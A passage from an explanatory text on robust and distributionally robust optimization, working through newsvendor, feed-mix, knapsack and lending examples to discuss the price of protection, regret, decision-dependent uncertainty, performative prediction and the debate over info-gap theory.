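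A smaller ball may not be enough, because sampling error and shift can add up. Say the shop allows 5 units for sampling error, and its five recorded weeks were all 5 units too high. Demand then falls by another 4 units. The order of 115 now has an expected profit of 668, below the 690 guaranteed with a radius of 5. A radius of 9 would have given a guarantee of 650, which would have held.

The same addition works with the faster rates. In the theorem of Azizian and colleagues, if the radius exceeds what sampling error requires, the excess covers every shift up to that size, as long as the radius stays below the upper limit. More data reduce the sampling part towards zero, but the allowance for shift remains. With ten million recorded weeks, the shop would still need a radius of about 4 to be safe against a fall of 4 units and still give up 40 of guaranteed profit.

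The shop also cannot determine from its recorded weeks how large ρ should be. Suppose two towns have identical sales records up to today. Demand continues as before in the first town, but in the second a competitor opens tomorrow and takes a fifth of the customers. Any formula that computes ρ from the records gives the same value in both towns. If that value is small, the certificate fails in the second town. If it is large, the shop in the first town gives up guaranteed profit unnecessarily.

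Records from several periods give some information about how much demand has shifted before. A shop with eleven years of sales can measure ten year-to-year changes and set ρ to the largest, although sampling error will distort each measurement. If the next change is exchangeable with the past ten, it will exceed the largest with a probability of at most 1 in 11. The shop has to assume this exchangeability, and it has a sample of only ten shifts, however many sales it recorded each year.

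## What does protection cost, and how close to the best is a protected choice?

A larger uncertainty set covers more errors but rules out more decisions, including some that do well when the errors are small. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured the resulting loss in performance on 90 linear problems from NETLIB, a public library of test problems.

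NETLIB doesn't record how accurate the data are, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used a rule of thumb. They assumed that a coefficient such as 8.598819 describes a technical process and is slightly wrong. They treated simple fractions, and all coefficients in equations, as exact. They computed each nominal solution, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent, and checked the constraints. Of the 90 nominal solutions, 13 violated a constraint by more than half of its required value. In six of those, the violation exceeded the whole required value, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent of that value.

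One constraint in PILOT4 shows how small errors can do this. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the nominal solution, one term adds about 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required amount. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all 0.1 percent off in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 105. That is 450 percent of the required amount, the worst-case violation given earlier. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 article attributes the 450 percent to errors of 0.01 percent, but the solution they print gives only 45 percent for errors of that size.) With random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the violation averaged 125 percent and exceeded 150 percent in 18 percent of trials.

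In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's tests, protecting against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent, though these errors were ten times the size that had made the 13 nominal solutions infeasible. They computed robust solutions with both interval and ellipsoidal sets, and the results were similar.

The study treated equations as exact, which avoided the hardest cases, because a fixed plan can rarely satisfy an equation for several values of its coefficients. Protecting against larger errors is also more expensive. In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and den Hertog (2017) report that when the errors could reach 1 percent, 27 of the 90 nominal solutions severely violated a constraint, and some robust solutions were up to 10 percent more expensive.

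### The price of a lower risk

Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value is lost as protection increases. In their knapsack problem, a shipper chooses from 200 items to maximize the value of a load that can weigh at most 4,000. Each item's weight may be off by up to 10 percent. Without protection, the best load is worth 5,592. It uses almost the whole limit, so with symmetric errors it is too heavy about half the time. The table shows how the risk of exceeding the limit and the value of the load change with the budget Γ, which limits how many weights can be at their worst at once.

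| Budget Γ | Probability of excess weight, at most | Value of the load | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.53% |

Reducing the risk to about half a percent lowers the value by 1.54 percent. Full protection lowers it by 5.5 percent, which is less than the 10 percent error in the weights. If every item may be 10 percent heavier than recorded, the recorded weights can add up to only 4,000/1.1 = 3,636, a reduction of 9 percent. The value falls by less than that because the shipper leaves out the items that are worth least for their weight.

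As with every budget set, these probabilities are valid only if the errors are independent. If the shipper weighed everything on the same faulty scale, only the guarantee in the last row would be certain to hold.

### Cheap and expensive protection

Protection worsens the objective only slightly when some decision is almost as good as the nominal solution and depends less on exact data. Suppose the farmer from the feed example pays 0.20 per kilogram for maize and 0.40 for soy meal. The nominal mix of 75 kilograms of maize and 25 of soy meal then costs 25. To allow for maize with 8.5 percent protein instead of 9, the farmer replaces one kilogram of maize with soy meal, which raises the cost by 0.8 percent. Soy meal contains so much protein that this one kilogram makes up for a drop of almost 6 percent in the maize's protein content.

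If the animals needed 45 kilograms of protein, only pure soy meal would meet the requirement in the nominal model. The robust problem would then have no solution if the soy meal's protein content were at all uncertain.

Engineering designs also differ in how much performance they lose to protection. On paper, the ellipsoidal antenna had more than three times the sidelobe level of the nominal design. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a bracket of thin bars to be as rigid as possible under a planned load. This nominal bracket could not withstand small additional forces, and it gave way more than 3,000 times as much under the worst load in the uncertainty set as under the planned load. A robust bracket of the same weight was only 0.24 percent less rigid under the planned load, and hardly any worse under the other loads.

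Protection can also be expensive because the robust counterpart handles each constraint separately. Suppose a wholesaler has to stock ten towns before demand is known. Each town expects to need 100 units and may need 120, but the extra demand never exceeds 40 units in total. Each town needs 120 units in some scenario, so the robust plan supplies 1,200 units, the same as it would without the limit on total extra demand, although the towns together never need more than 1,040.

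Roos and den Hertog instead limit the expected shortage summed over all constraints. Their ambiguity set fixes each uncertain quantity's range, mean and average absolute deviation from the mean. Suppose each town's demand lies between 80 and 120, with a mean of 100 and an average absolute deviation of 4. In the worst distribution, demand is 100 with probability 0.8, and 80 or 120 with probability 0.1 each. The expected shortage per town is then at most 2 units if each town stocks 100, and at most 1 if each stocks 110.

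In some NETLIB problems, full protection against errors of 1 percent raised the cost by more than 4 percent. Roos and den Hertog found solutions that cut the worst-case expected violation by more than half and cost only 0.1 percent more. Such solutions are a good choice if violating a constraint only makes a delivery late. But they still allow violations, so they are unsuitable for a constraint that must never fail.

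### From guaranteed results to regret

A decision with a good certificate may still have a much higher expected cost than the best decision for the true distribution. The certificate helps bound this gap, which is called regret. Let V be the worst-case expected cost of the chosen decision over the ambiguity set, and B the lowest expected cost that any decision could reach under any distribution in the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the chosen decision has expected cost at most V and the best decision has expected cost at least B, so the regret is at most V − B.

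The regret bound can be loose, as the newsvendor example shows. When the shop knew only that mean demand was between 80 and 100, with a standard deviation of at most 20, it ordered 95 units and had a guaranteed expected profit of 560. A shop that knew each week's demand in advance would earn 8 per unit, or at most 800 on average. For profits, the bound is the highest attainable value minus the guarantee, so the regret is at most 800 − 560 = 240.

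But these two figures can't occur together. The profit of 560 requires a mean of 80, and the profit of 800 requires a mean of 100. If the mean is 80, even advance knowledge would earn only 640, so the regret is at most 80. A tighter bound compares both profits under the same distribution. If the mean is μ, Scarf's parabola shows that an order of x units has a regret of at most

5√(400 + (x − μ)²) − 3(x − μ).

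For an order of 95, this reaches its maximum of 118 at a mean of 100, so the true bound on regret is about half of 240.

The shop can also choose the order that minimizes its largest regret, an approach called minimax regret. That order is about 106 units.

| Order | Lowest expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 560 | 118 |
| 106 | 554 | 86 |
| 115 | 543 | 97 |

Ordering 106 units instead of 95 lowers the shop's guaranteed profit by 6 and its largest regret by 32. The shop can't do much better, because its regret can reach 80 even when it knows the mean.

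How hard minimax regret is to compute depends on whom the decision-maker is compared with. If the comparison is with someone who knows every outcome in advance, the analyst can subtract the best attainable loss for each outcome from the decision's loss, which gives an ordinary distributionally robust problem with a new loss function. If it is with someone who knows only the distribution, the best alternative changes with the distribution, and the largest regret is usually much harder to find.

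### The dispute over the worst case

Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s that a decision should be judged by its worst expected loss, and robust optimization follows this rule. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed using the largest regret instead, because Wald's rule can exclude an excellent option for having a slightly worse worst case.

Suppose a street trader can carry only one kind of goods, and the profit depends on the weather:

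| Goods | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 8 | 0 |
| Newspapers | 2 | 4 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 10 |

If the trader can buy only sunglasses or newspapers, Wald's rule selects newspapers, which earn at least 2. Savage's rule selects sunglasses, because their largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for newspapers. If the trader can also buy umbrellas, the best profit in rain rises to 10, so the largest regret is 10 for sunglasses, 6 for newspapers and 8 for umbrellas. Savage's rule now selects newspapers. Many decision theorists consider this a serious flaw, because adding an option the trader doesn't choose has reversed the ranking of the other two.

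Wald's rule doesn't have this flaw, but its choice of newspapers is also questionable when umbrellas are available, because either sunglasses or umbrellas have a higher expected profit than newspapers whatever the probability of rain. The problem disappears if the trader can carry a mixture. Wald's rule then selects five ninths sunglasses and four ninths umbrellas, which earns 4.44 in any weather, more than newspapers ever earn. This mixture is also one of the best choices for someone who thinks the probability of rain is exactly four ninths. When decisions can be mixed, Wald's rule often selects an option that also maximizes expected profit under the least favourable probabilities.

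In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a version of Wald's rule from axioms about preferences. Suppose one bet pays 10 if it rains, another pays 10 if it doesn't, and a person considers them equally good. Half of each bet together pays 5 for certain. Someone who maximizes expected value with a single probability must consider this combination no better than either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the person to prefer it because its expected value doesn't depend on the unknown probability of rain. They keep most of the usual requirements, such as that preferences are transitive and that an option at least as good in every state is never ranked lower. They prove that a person who satisfies their axioms chooses as if ranking each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

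The theorem shows that this kind of caution can be consistent, but not that everyone should be cautious. The set in the theorem describes a person's preferences, so an analyst who builds an ambiguity set from data still has to explain why the decision maker should use that set.

Bayesians object that a set without weights discards information. Suppose the shop thinks mean demand is 95 percent likely to be 100 and 5 percent likely to be 80. If the shape of the distribution remains unknown, an order of 115 guarantees an average profit of 711, while the cautious order of 95 guarantees 676. The cautious order has the better guarantee only if the lower mean is more than 70 percent likely, but the interval from 80 to 100 leaves out the shop's belief that the lower mean is improbable.

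Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reply, in their textbook with El Ghaoui, that trustworthy weights are often unavailable. They doubt that it makes sense to assign a probability distribution to the true coefficients of PILOT4, because these are fixed numbers, though nobody knows them exactly. Even when the data are random, estimating a general distribution of many variables can require an unrealistic number of observations. They also question what a probabilistic guarantee is worth to someone who faces a risk only once, as with a pension, because frequencies even out only over many repetitions, such as playing the lottery every week.

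A Bayesian can answer that probabilities may express degrees of belief, which also apply to fixed quantities and single decisions. The reply is therefore stronger against claims to know frequencies than against the use of beliefs. Bertsimas (2011) argues more modestly that planning for the worst case may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty isn't random or information about its distribution isn't readily available. Robust problems may also be attractive because they are easier to solve.

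The disagreement narrows if the analyst includes reliable weights in the ambiguity set. With probabilities of 95 and 5 percent for the two means, overall demand has a mean of 99 and a standard deviation of about 20.5. Scarf's rule then gives an order of 114 units and a guarantee of 710, almost the same as the best result with explicit weights. The Bayesian objection is therefore strongest against sets that leave out something the analyst knows. When nobody has a basis for weights, the two sides still disagree about whether to assume some anyway.

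### Choosing among equally robust decisions

A decision can be optimal in the worst case and still be needlessly poor in other cases. Suppose a farmer grows wheat on a main field and can plant beans on a spare plot at no extra cost. The price of beans will be between 0 and 3 per kilogram. In the worst case the beans are worthless, so the guaranteed income is the same whether the farmer plants the plot or leaves it empty. A solver may therefore return either plan, although planting is never worse and is better whenever the price is above 0.

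In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis therefore look for Pareto robustly optimal decisions. Such a decision has the best possible worst-case result, and no other decision does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The empty plot is not Pareto robustly optimal.

For linear problems, the analyst can find such a decision by solving one more problem. The analyst takes any robust solution, picks a scenario inside the uncertainty set and away from its boundary, such as a bean price of 1.5, and solves for the change that raises income most in that scenario without reducing it in any other. If no change raises income there, the original solution was already Pareto robustly optimal. Otherwise, the improved solution is. One interior scenario is enough to reveal any improvement because the change in income is a linear function of the prices. If such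 a function is never negative on the set but is positive somewhere in it, it is positive at every interior point.

The extra problem is no harder in kind than the original, and the guarantee stays the same. In numerical experiments on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, Iancu and Trichakis found that these solutions could do significantly better outside the worst case. But because the method keeps the guarantee fixed, it can't trade a little guaranteed profit for much lower regret, as the shop did by ordering 106 units instead of 95.

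### Setting a target instead of a radius

In robust satisficing, proposed by Long, Sim and Zhou, the analyst specifies an acceptable expected cost τ instead of a radius. If P̂ is the empirical distribution, the solver looks for the decision x with the smallest number k such that

E_Q[h(x, ξ)] ≤ τ + k·W(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q.

The number k, called the fragility, limits how much the expected cost can exceed the target for each unit of distance from the data. This certificate covers every distribution, but its bound rises with distance, whereas the certificate for a Wasserstein ball has a fixed bound and covers only distributions inside the ball. Choosing Q = P̂ shows that the target can't be lower than the best average cost on the data. A higher target allows a less fragile decision.

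*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example. The decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|, where z has always been 1 in the data. The ordinary solution is x = 1, with no loss. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst-case loss is 1 − x + xr. This is lowest at x = 1 as long as r is below 1, so the distributionally robust decision is the same as the ordinary one. With a target of 0.6, robust satisficing chooses x = 0.4 and has a fragility of 0.4. The table gives the losses if z later takes a different value.

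| New value of z | Ordinary and distributionally robust (x = 1) | Satisficing (x = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

Satisficing performs worse if nothing changes and better after a large shift in either direction. Whether the better performance after a shift is worth a guaranteed loss of 0.6 today depends on how likely such a shift is, which neither method can determine.

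Li and colleagues bound the regret of distributionally robust optimization and satisficing under the new distribution, relative to the best decision for that distribution. Let D be the distance between the old and new distributions, and L the largest change in loss per unit of distance. For ordinary optimization, the shift adds L·D to the bound. Distributionally robust optimization reduces this term to L times the part of D that exceeds the radius, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. Satisficing reduces it to k·D, but adds the amount by which the target exceeds the lowest average loss on the data. All three bounds also include a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), and the difference between the lowest attainable losses before and after the shift.

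Which bound is lower depends on what the analyst knows about the shift. If its size is known but not its direction, the analyst can set the radius to that size. The shift term then disappears for distributionally robust optimization but not for satisficing, while the two penalties are almost equal, so distributionally robust optimization has the lower bound. If the direction is known but not the size, the analyst has to guess the size and derive both the radius and the target from that. Satisficing has the lower bound if the guess is much too small, for example at most 60 percent of the true shift when the fragility is 0.4 and L = 1. If the guess is correct or too large, the bounds do not show which method is better.

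These results compare upper bounds, so a method with a higher bound may still have the lower loss. They also depend on how Li and colleagues convert a guess into a radius and a target. Li and colleagues cite a result by Wang and co-authors that, for convex problems of this kind, both methods give the same decision when the radius and target are suitably chosen. In the small example, a radius of exactly 1 gives every x the same worst-case loss, so x = 0.4 is also a distributionally robust solution. In practice, the choice between the methods depends on whether the analyst can judge a plausible distance or an acceptable loss more reliably.

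Li and colleagues also simulated a network of stores that order stock before they know demand and can later transfer goods or place expensive emergency orders. Demand would rise, and the planner had to guess by how much. When early orders were cheap and the guess was far too low, satisficing had a lower total cost than distributionally robust optimization. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and distributionally robust optimization did better once the planner also overestimated the rise.

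## When does a correct certificate fail to describe reality?

A decision can be bad even with a correctly proved certificate if the real case lies outside the set of cases the certificate covers, or if the quantity it bounds leaves out something that matters.

### Cases that the set leaves out

The shop that expected demand between 60 and 140 ordered 60 units and was guaranteed a profit of 480. If roadworks cut demand to 30, it earns 180. Rahimian and Mehrotra note that robust optimization ignores everything about a distribution except its support, the range of possible values. The guarantee of 480 therefore depends entirely on the lower end of that range.

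Widening the range to every conceivable demand doesn't help much. Once demand can be zero, every order loses its full cost in the worst case, so the robust decision is to order nothing. It is better to state how fast the result deteriorates outside the uncertainty set, as Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski proposed. If the shop orders 60 units, it can guarantee a profit of 480 minus 10 for each unit by which demand falls below 60, without knowing how low demand might go.

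But this bound only covers changes in demand. If a faulty unit injures a customer who then claims 5,000, the shop loses far more than it paid for its stock. The bound doesn't cover this loss because the model has no variable for injury claims.

An analyst can add omitted variables one by one, but Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, argues that the list can't be complete when people are involved. What people know influences how they behave, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, so even a model that fits the past perfectly can't fully predict their future behavior. He calls this Shackle-Popper indeterminism, after an economist and a philosopher who developed the idea separately. It seriously limits forecasts of competitors' behavior but matters little when estimating the protein content of maize.

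Spare capacity gives some protection against causes nobody has named. The workshop's plan needed at most 92 of its 100 machine-hours. The other 8 hours can absorb a breakdown, a power cut or a sick operator if the workshop loses no more than 8 hours, but they don't help with a bad batch of steel.

### Extremes that occur together

A set can also have the right range for every parameter but contain the wrong combinations of values. Suppose a farmer expects an income of 100 from wheat and 100 from barley, and each may be up to 30 higher or lower. The table compares four sets with these ranges. For the ellipses, the lowest total is 200 − 30√(2 + 2ρ), where ρ describes how strongly the two incomes move together.

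| Uncertainty set | Lowest total income |
|---|---|
| Box | 140 |
| Ellipse, incomes rise and fall together (ρ = 0.9) | 142 |
| Ellipse, incomes unrelated (ρ = 0) | 158 |
| Ellipse, one income rises when the other falls (ρ = −0.9) | 187 |

If the farmer has to repay a loan of 150, the ellipse for unrelated incomes certifies that the farmer can repay it. But a drought that cuts both incomes to 72 leaves only 144, even though each income is within its own range. The box is too cautious if one crop does well in wet years and the other in dry years, because it rules out a repayment that the farmer could always make.

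Even a box can miss a joint extreme if the analyst measured each range while everything else was normal. Suppose closing either of two bridges delays a delivery by 20 minutes, but closing both delays it by two hours. A box built from the single closures has a worst case of 40 minutes.

The same difficulty arises with probabilities. If two flood barriers each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if the same storms break both. An ambiguity set containing every joint distribution with the two known failure probabilities gives a valid bound of 1 in 100. The analyst can lower the bound by assuming independence, one of the structural properties that Kuhn and colleagues list for ambiguity sets. If that assumption is wrong, the true risk may be a hundred times the certified one.

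Records help to choose between these sets only if they include an event that pushes both incomes to their extremes together. If droughts occur in one year in 20, 20 years of records have a 36 percent chance of containing none, and the two incomes may look unrelated in years without one.

### When the decision changes demand

The certificates so far used the same uncertainty set for every decision. Suppose a shop sells between 90 and 110 units a week at a price of 10, each unit costs it 2, and the owner considers prices from 8 to 14. With a fixed set of 90 to 110 units, the robust decision is to order 90 units and charge 14, for a guaranteed profit of 1,080. But if each increase of 1 in the price reduces weekly demand by 10 units, demand at a price of 14 is between 50 and 70, and the profit is between 520 and 800. At the old price, the shop would have earned at least 720.

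Enlarging the fixed set makes the certificate true but leaves the recommendation poor. If demand may be anywhere from 50 to 110 at every price, the robust price is still 14, because a higher price earns more at any given demand. The guarantee is now 600, which the shop can achieve, but it could have earned more by not raising the price.

The remedy is a decision-dependent ambiguity set 𝒫(x), which moves with the decision:

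min over x of sup over Q in 𝒫(x) of E_Q[h(x, ξ)].

For the shop, demand at price p lies between 190 − 10p and 210 − 10p. The shop orders enough to meet the lowest possible demand, which guarantees a profit of (p − 2)(190 − 10p). This guaranteed profit reaches its maximum of 722.50 at a price of 10.50. Problems in which the decision affects the uncertain quantities are often harder to solve, because the decision is multiplied by quantities that depend on it.

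This solution requires knowing how customers respond to prices. Suppose the shop knows only that raising the price by 1 loses between 5 and 15 customers, and that cutting it by 1 gains between 5 and 15. In the worst case, the increase loses 15 customers and the cut gains only 5. Either change lowers the guarantee, so the robust price is 10, the only price for which the shop has data. If the shop keeps charging that price, it never learns how its customers respond to a change.

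Estimating how demand responds to price would take an experiment, at some cost. If demand is spread evenly over a range of 20 units, charging two prices that differ by 1 for ten weeks each still leaves an error of about 5 customers either way in the estimated response.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same feedback for predictive models. A prediction is called performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of borrowers and defaults that results when the bank uses a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss under D(θ).

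A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the distribution it produces, so refitting it to new data from that distribution would not change it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can differ, and their formulas also work for a simplified bank. Suppose that when everyone pays the same interest rate, risky borrowers have a 70 percent probability of default and safe ones have a 30 percent probability. The bank predicts a default probability of 50 percent plus θ for risky borrowers and 50 percent minus θ for safe ones, and sets its rates based on these predictions. Those rates change the true probabilities to 70 percent plus θ/4 for risky borrowers and 30 percent minus θ/4 for safe ones.

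A model fitted to the old data predicts that 70 percent of risky borrowers will default, so θ is 20 percentage points. Once the bank uses it, 75 percent of them default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 75 percent, and the default rate rises to 76.25 percent. Each retraining shrinks the remaining gap to a quarter of its previous size, and predictions and outcomes converge to 76.7 percent. The average squared error of this stable model is 0.179.

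The optimal model has a squared error of 0.170. It predicts that 90 percent of risky borrowers will default, but 80 percent do. Although its predictions are wrong, the interest rates based on them push the two groups further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. A bank that only checks whether its forecasts come true would choose the stable model and could not see from those forecasts that its interest rates had caused some of the defaults.

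Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, and if the distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They measure the reaction by the smallest number ε for which

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′,

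where W is the Wasserstein distance. This number also provides a decision-dependent ambiguity set. Take a ball around the data that the current model θ₀ produced, and add ε‖θ − θ₀‖ to the radius that sampling error requires. By the triangle inequality, the ball contains the distribution that a new model θ would produce whenever the original ball contains the current one. The further the new model departs from the current one, the larger the ball has to be.

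Researchers have combined retraining with ambiguity sets. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one method that retrains against a set of distributions at every round to converge faster, and another that aims for stability while protecting underrepresented groups. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) also addresses such groups. As with the bank, a stable model may not have the lowest performative risk.

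All of this needs a bound on how people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes a smooth response, whereas other models of strategic behavior start from what people want. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also requires that the same model produce the same distribution whenever it is used. Borrowers who gradually learn how the bank scores them violate this condition.

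### What the objective leaves out

A certificate covers only the loss h(x, ξ) and the constraints that the analyst wrote down. If a harm appears in neither, the certificate doesn't account for it at any value of ξ. Enlarging the set of values only makes the decision more conservative with respect to the loss and constraints already in the model.

A robust solution can be worse than the nominal one. Suppose a dealer offers the farmer a by-product that contains 45 percent protein, the same as soy meal, but costs 0.30 per kilogram instead of 0.40. The farmer doesn't know that it stunts the animals' growth if it makes up more than a tenth of their feed. The nominal solution for 100 kilograms of feed now contains 25 kilograms of the by-product and no soy meal. If the farmer allows for the by-product containing only 40 percent protein, the robust solution uses 29 kilograms of it. Allowing for 35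 percent raises the amount to almost 35 kilograms. The protein certificate is correct each time, but the added by-product does the animals more harm.

Once the farmer knows about the problem, adding a limit of 10 kilograms solves it. The cheapest mix then also contains 15 kilograms of soy meal and costs 24, compared with 22.50 for the harmful mix. If the safe limit is uncertain, the robust solution uses the lowest plausible value. Robust optimization handles such a constraint easily, but only if someone thinks to include it in the model.

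Including uncertainty about the objective can help when the farmer suspects a harm but doesn't know its size. Suppose each kilogram of by-product reduces growth by an amount worth between 0 and 0.15. In the worst case, its true price is 0.45, more than soy meal's, so the robust solution avoids it. If the upper limit were 0.08, the true price would be at most 0.38, and the robust solution would use only the by-product and maize. The robust solution therefore depends on how large the harm could be, which the farmer can try to find out. A harm that the farmer doesn't suspect is absent from every objective in the set, so adding more objectives of the same kind gives no protection against it.

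A cruder safeguard is to limit how far the optimizer can depart from familiar decisions, much like hedging against an imperfect reward model. A farmer who caps any new ingredient at 10 percent of the feed chooses the safe mix without knowing that the by-product is harmful. The cap adds 1.50 to the cost of 100 kilograms of feed if the by-product is harmless, and it doesn't help if the familiar feed was already bad for the animals.

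### A set around a poor estimate

Sometimes the analyst has the right variables and the right objective but only a poor estimate of the parameters. Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for such cases. The analyst starts with an estimate ũ and a family of sets U(α, ũ), which contain only the estimate at α = 0 and grow with α. If R(q, u) is the reward from decision q when the parameters are u, and r is the lowest acceptable reward, the robustness of q is

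the greatest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ).

The analyst chooses the most robust decision. By the same logic, an option estimated at 8 beat one estimated at 10 in the discussion of the optimizer's curse.

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that this procedure ignores the severity of the uncertainty. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10 for each unit invested. The estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, and the uncertainty sets are circles around this pair. Under info-gap theory, the best choice is to put 60 percent into the first asset, which gives a robustness of 7.2. No other division can be more robust, because every division earns 10 at the pair (10, 10), which is 7.2 away from the estimate, and less than 10 just beyond it.

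If the estimates had been 20 and 20, the recommended share would be 50 percent and the robustness 14.1. The robustness almost doubles because the investor guessed more optimistically. Sniedovich asks why anyone who knows very little about the assets should prefer one of these answers to the other.

He also proves that the size of the whole region of possible values doesn't affect the answer, as long as the region extends slightly beyond the largest set the analysis uses. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, calls the part of the region outside that set a "No Man's Land" because nothing there affects the result. Suppose, for example, that an uncertain number lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 50. Plan A works if the number is between 40 and 60. Plan B works for every value except those between 55 and 58. Plan A has a robustness of 10 and plan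 B only 5, so plan A is the better choice under info-gap theory, although plan B works for 97 percent of the range.

Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually grow without limit. He adds that it doesn't assume the estimate is correct, since it measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. The second point is fair, but the first doesn't answer the objection. However far the sets extend in principle, the calculation stops at the first failure, so it still ignores everything plan B achieves beyond 58.

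Ben-Haim's stronger reply is that ordinary worst-case optimization requires the decision maker to know a limit on the possible error, whereas info-gap theory requires only the lowest acceptable result. The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose that with an error of size α, one plan earns at least 10 − α and another at least 14 − 2α. If errors can reach 5, the worst case is 5 for the first plan and 4 for the second, so worst-case optimization selects the first. If the decision maker needs 8, the first plan earns enough for errors up to 2 and the second for errors up to 3, so info-gap theory selects the second. Neither plan guarantees 8 if errors can reach 5.

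Sniedovich proves that info-gap theory is nevertheless a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. He treats α as part of the decision and scores a pair (q, α) as α if the reward is acceptable throughout U(α, ũ) and as zero otherwise. Ben-Haim accepts that the worst-case rule can always describe an info-gap choice if one assumes a suitable limit on the error. But he objects that real decision makers can't adjust their beliefs about that limit to get the answer they need. This part of the dispute is largely about what to call the method.

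It matters more whether the most robust decision is also the most likely to succeed. Ben-Haim cites theorems showing that it is, under particular conditions. Plans A and B show why those conditions are necessary. Plan A is more likely to succeed if the number is very likely to be close to 50, but if all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, plan A succeeds 20 percent of the time and plan B 97 percent. Ben-Haim also points to evidence that robust strategies are followed by foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition would eliminate those who bet badly. But animals and traders face similar choices repeatedly, so their estimates are probably much better than the wild guesses that worry Sniedovich.

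Sniedovich concedes that solid data may justify an estimate, though he would then no longer call the uncertainty severe. Without such data, he advises repeating the analysis with other estimates. For the investor, an equal split has a robustness of 7.1 around the first estimate, close to the maximum of 7.2, and is optimal around the second, so it looks sensible if these are the only two candidates. But as the estimate moves from (10, 20) to (20, 10), the recommended share of the first asset goes from 0 to 100 percent.

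The contrast Sniedovich draws between info-gap theory and robust optimization, in which he says the analyst tries to represent the whole region of uncertainty, is less sharp in practice. Ellipsoids and budget sets are also centered on nominal values, and a Wasserstein ball is centered on the recorded data. If the center is wrong, the certificate can fail, as the newsvendor's did when the mean was wrong. An analyst with a good sample can bound the distance between the center and the truth, which an analyst who guessed the center can't do.

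### A set of sets

An analyst who doubts the set could protect against several sets at once. Suppose one adviser recommends a Wasserstein radius of 5 for the shop and another recommends 9. The worst case over both balls is the worst case over the larger one, so the guarantee for an order of 115 falls from 690 to 650. In general, the worst case over a family of sets equals the worst case over their union, and someone still has to justify that larger set. Weighting the two guarantees equally gives an average of 670, but the weights then need a justification, and the shop still earns only 650 if it faces the worst distribution in the larger ball.

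The shape of the set raises the same question as its size. In Sniedovich's example, a circle assumes that the estimates of the two assets' values can be equally far off. If the first estimate can be off by twice as much as the second, the set becomes an ellipse and the recommended share of the first asset falls from 60 to 27 percent. To choose between the two shapes, the investor needs to know how the possible errors compare, and that knowledge is uncertain too.

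More observations don't end the regress. Ben-Haim recalls Hume's argument that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and experience cannot prove this without circularity. He illustrates it with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes an emerald that is green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The observations alone don't rule out that emeralds will turn blue, though nobody expects it. The same problem arose with the two towns that had identical sales records and different futures, but there the unwelcome possibility was realistic.

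Ben-Haim still sees a point in analysis, and quotes John Locke's remark about a man who refuses to use his legs because he has no wings. One practical response is to report how large the uncertainty set can become before the result is unacceptable. If the shop needs an average profit of 600, an order of 115 meets that target for any radius up to 14. The owner then has to judge whether demand could shift by that much, which may be easier than choosing a radius in the abstract. Ben-Haim calls deciding how much robustness is enough a value judgment.

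Data can inform some of these judgments more than others:

| Assumption | What data can test | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each parameter | Whether past values fell inside it | Whether future values will |
| Dependence between parameters | How they moved together under recorded conditions | How they move together in an extreme that hasn't occurred |
| Response to the decision | The effect of decisions that someone has tried | The effect of untried decisions, and whether people will adapt |
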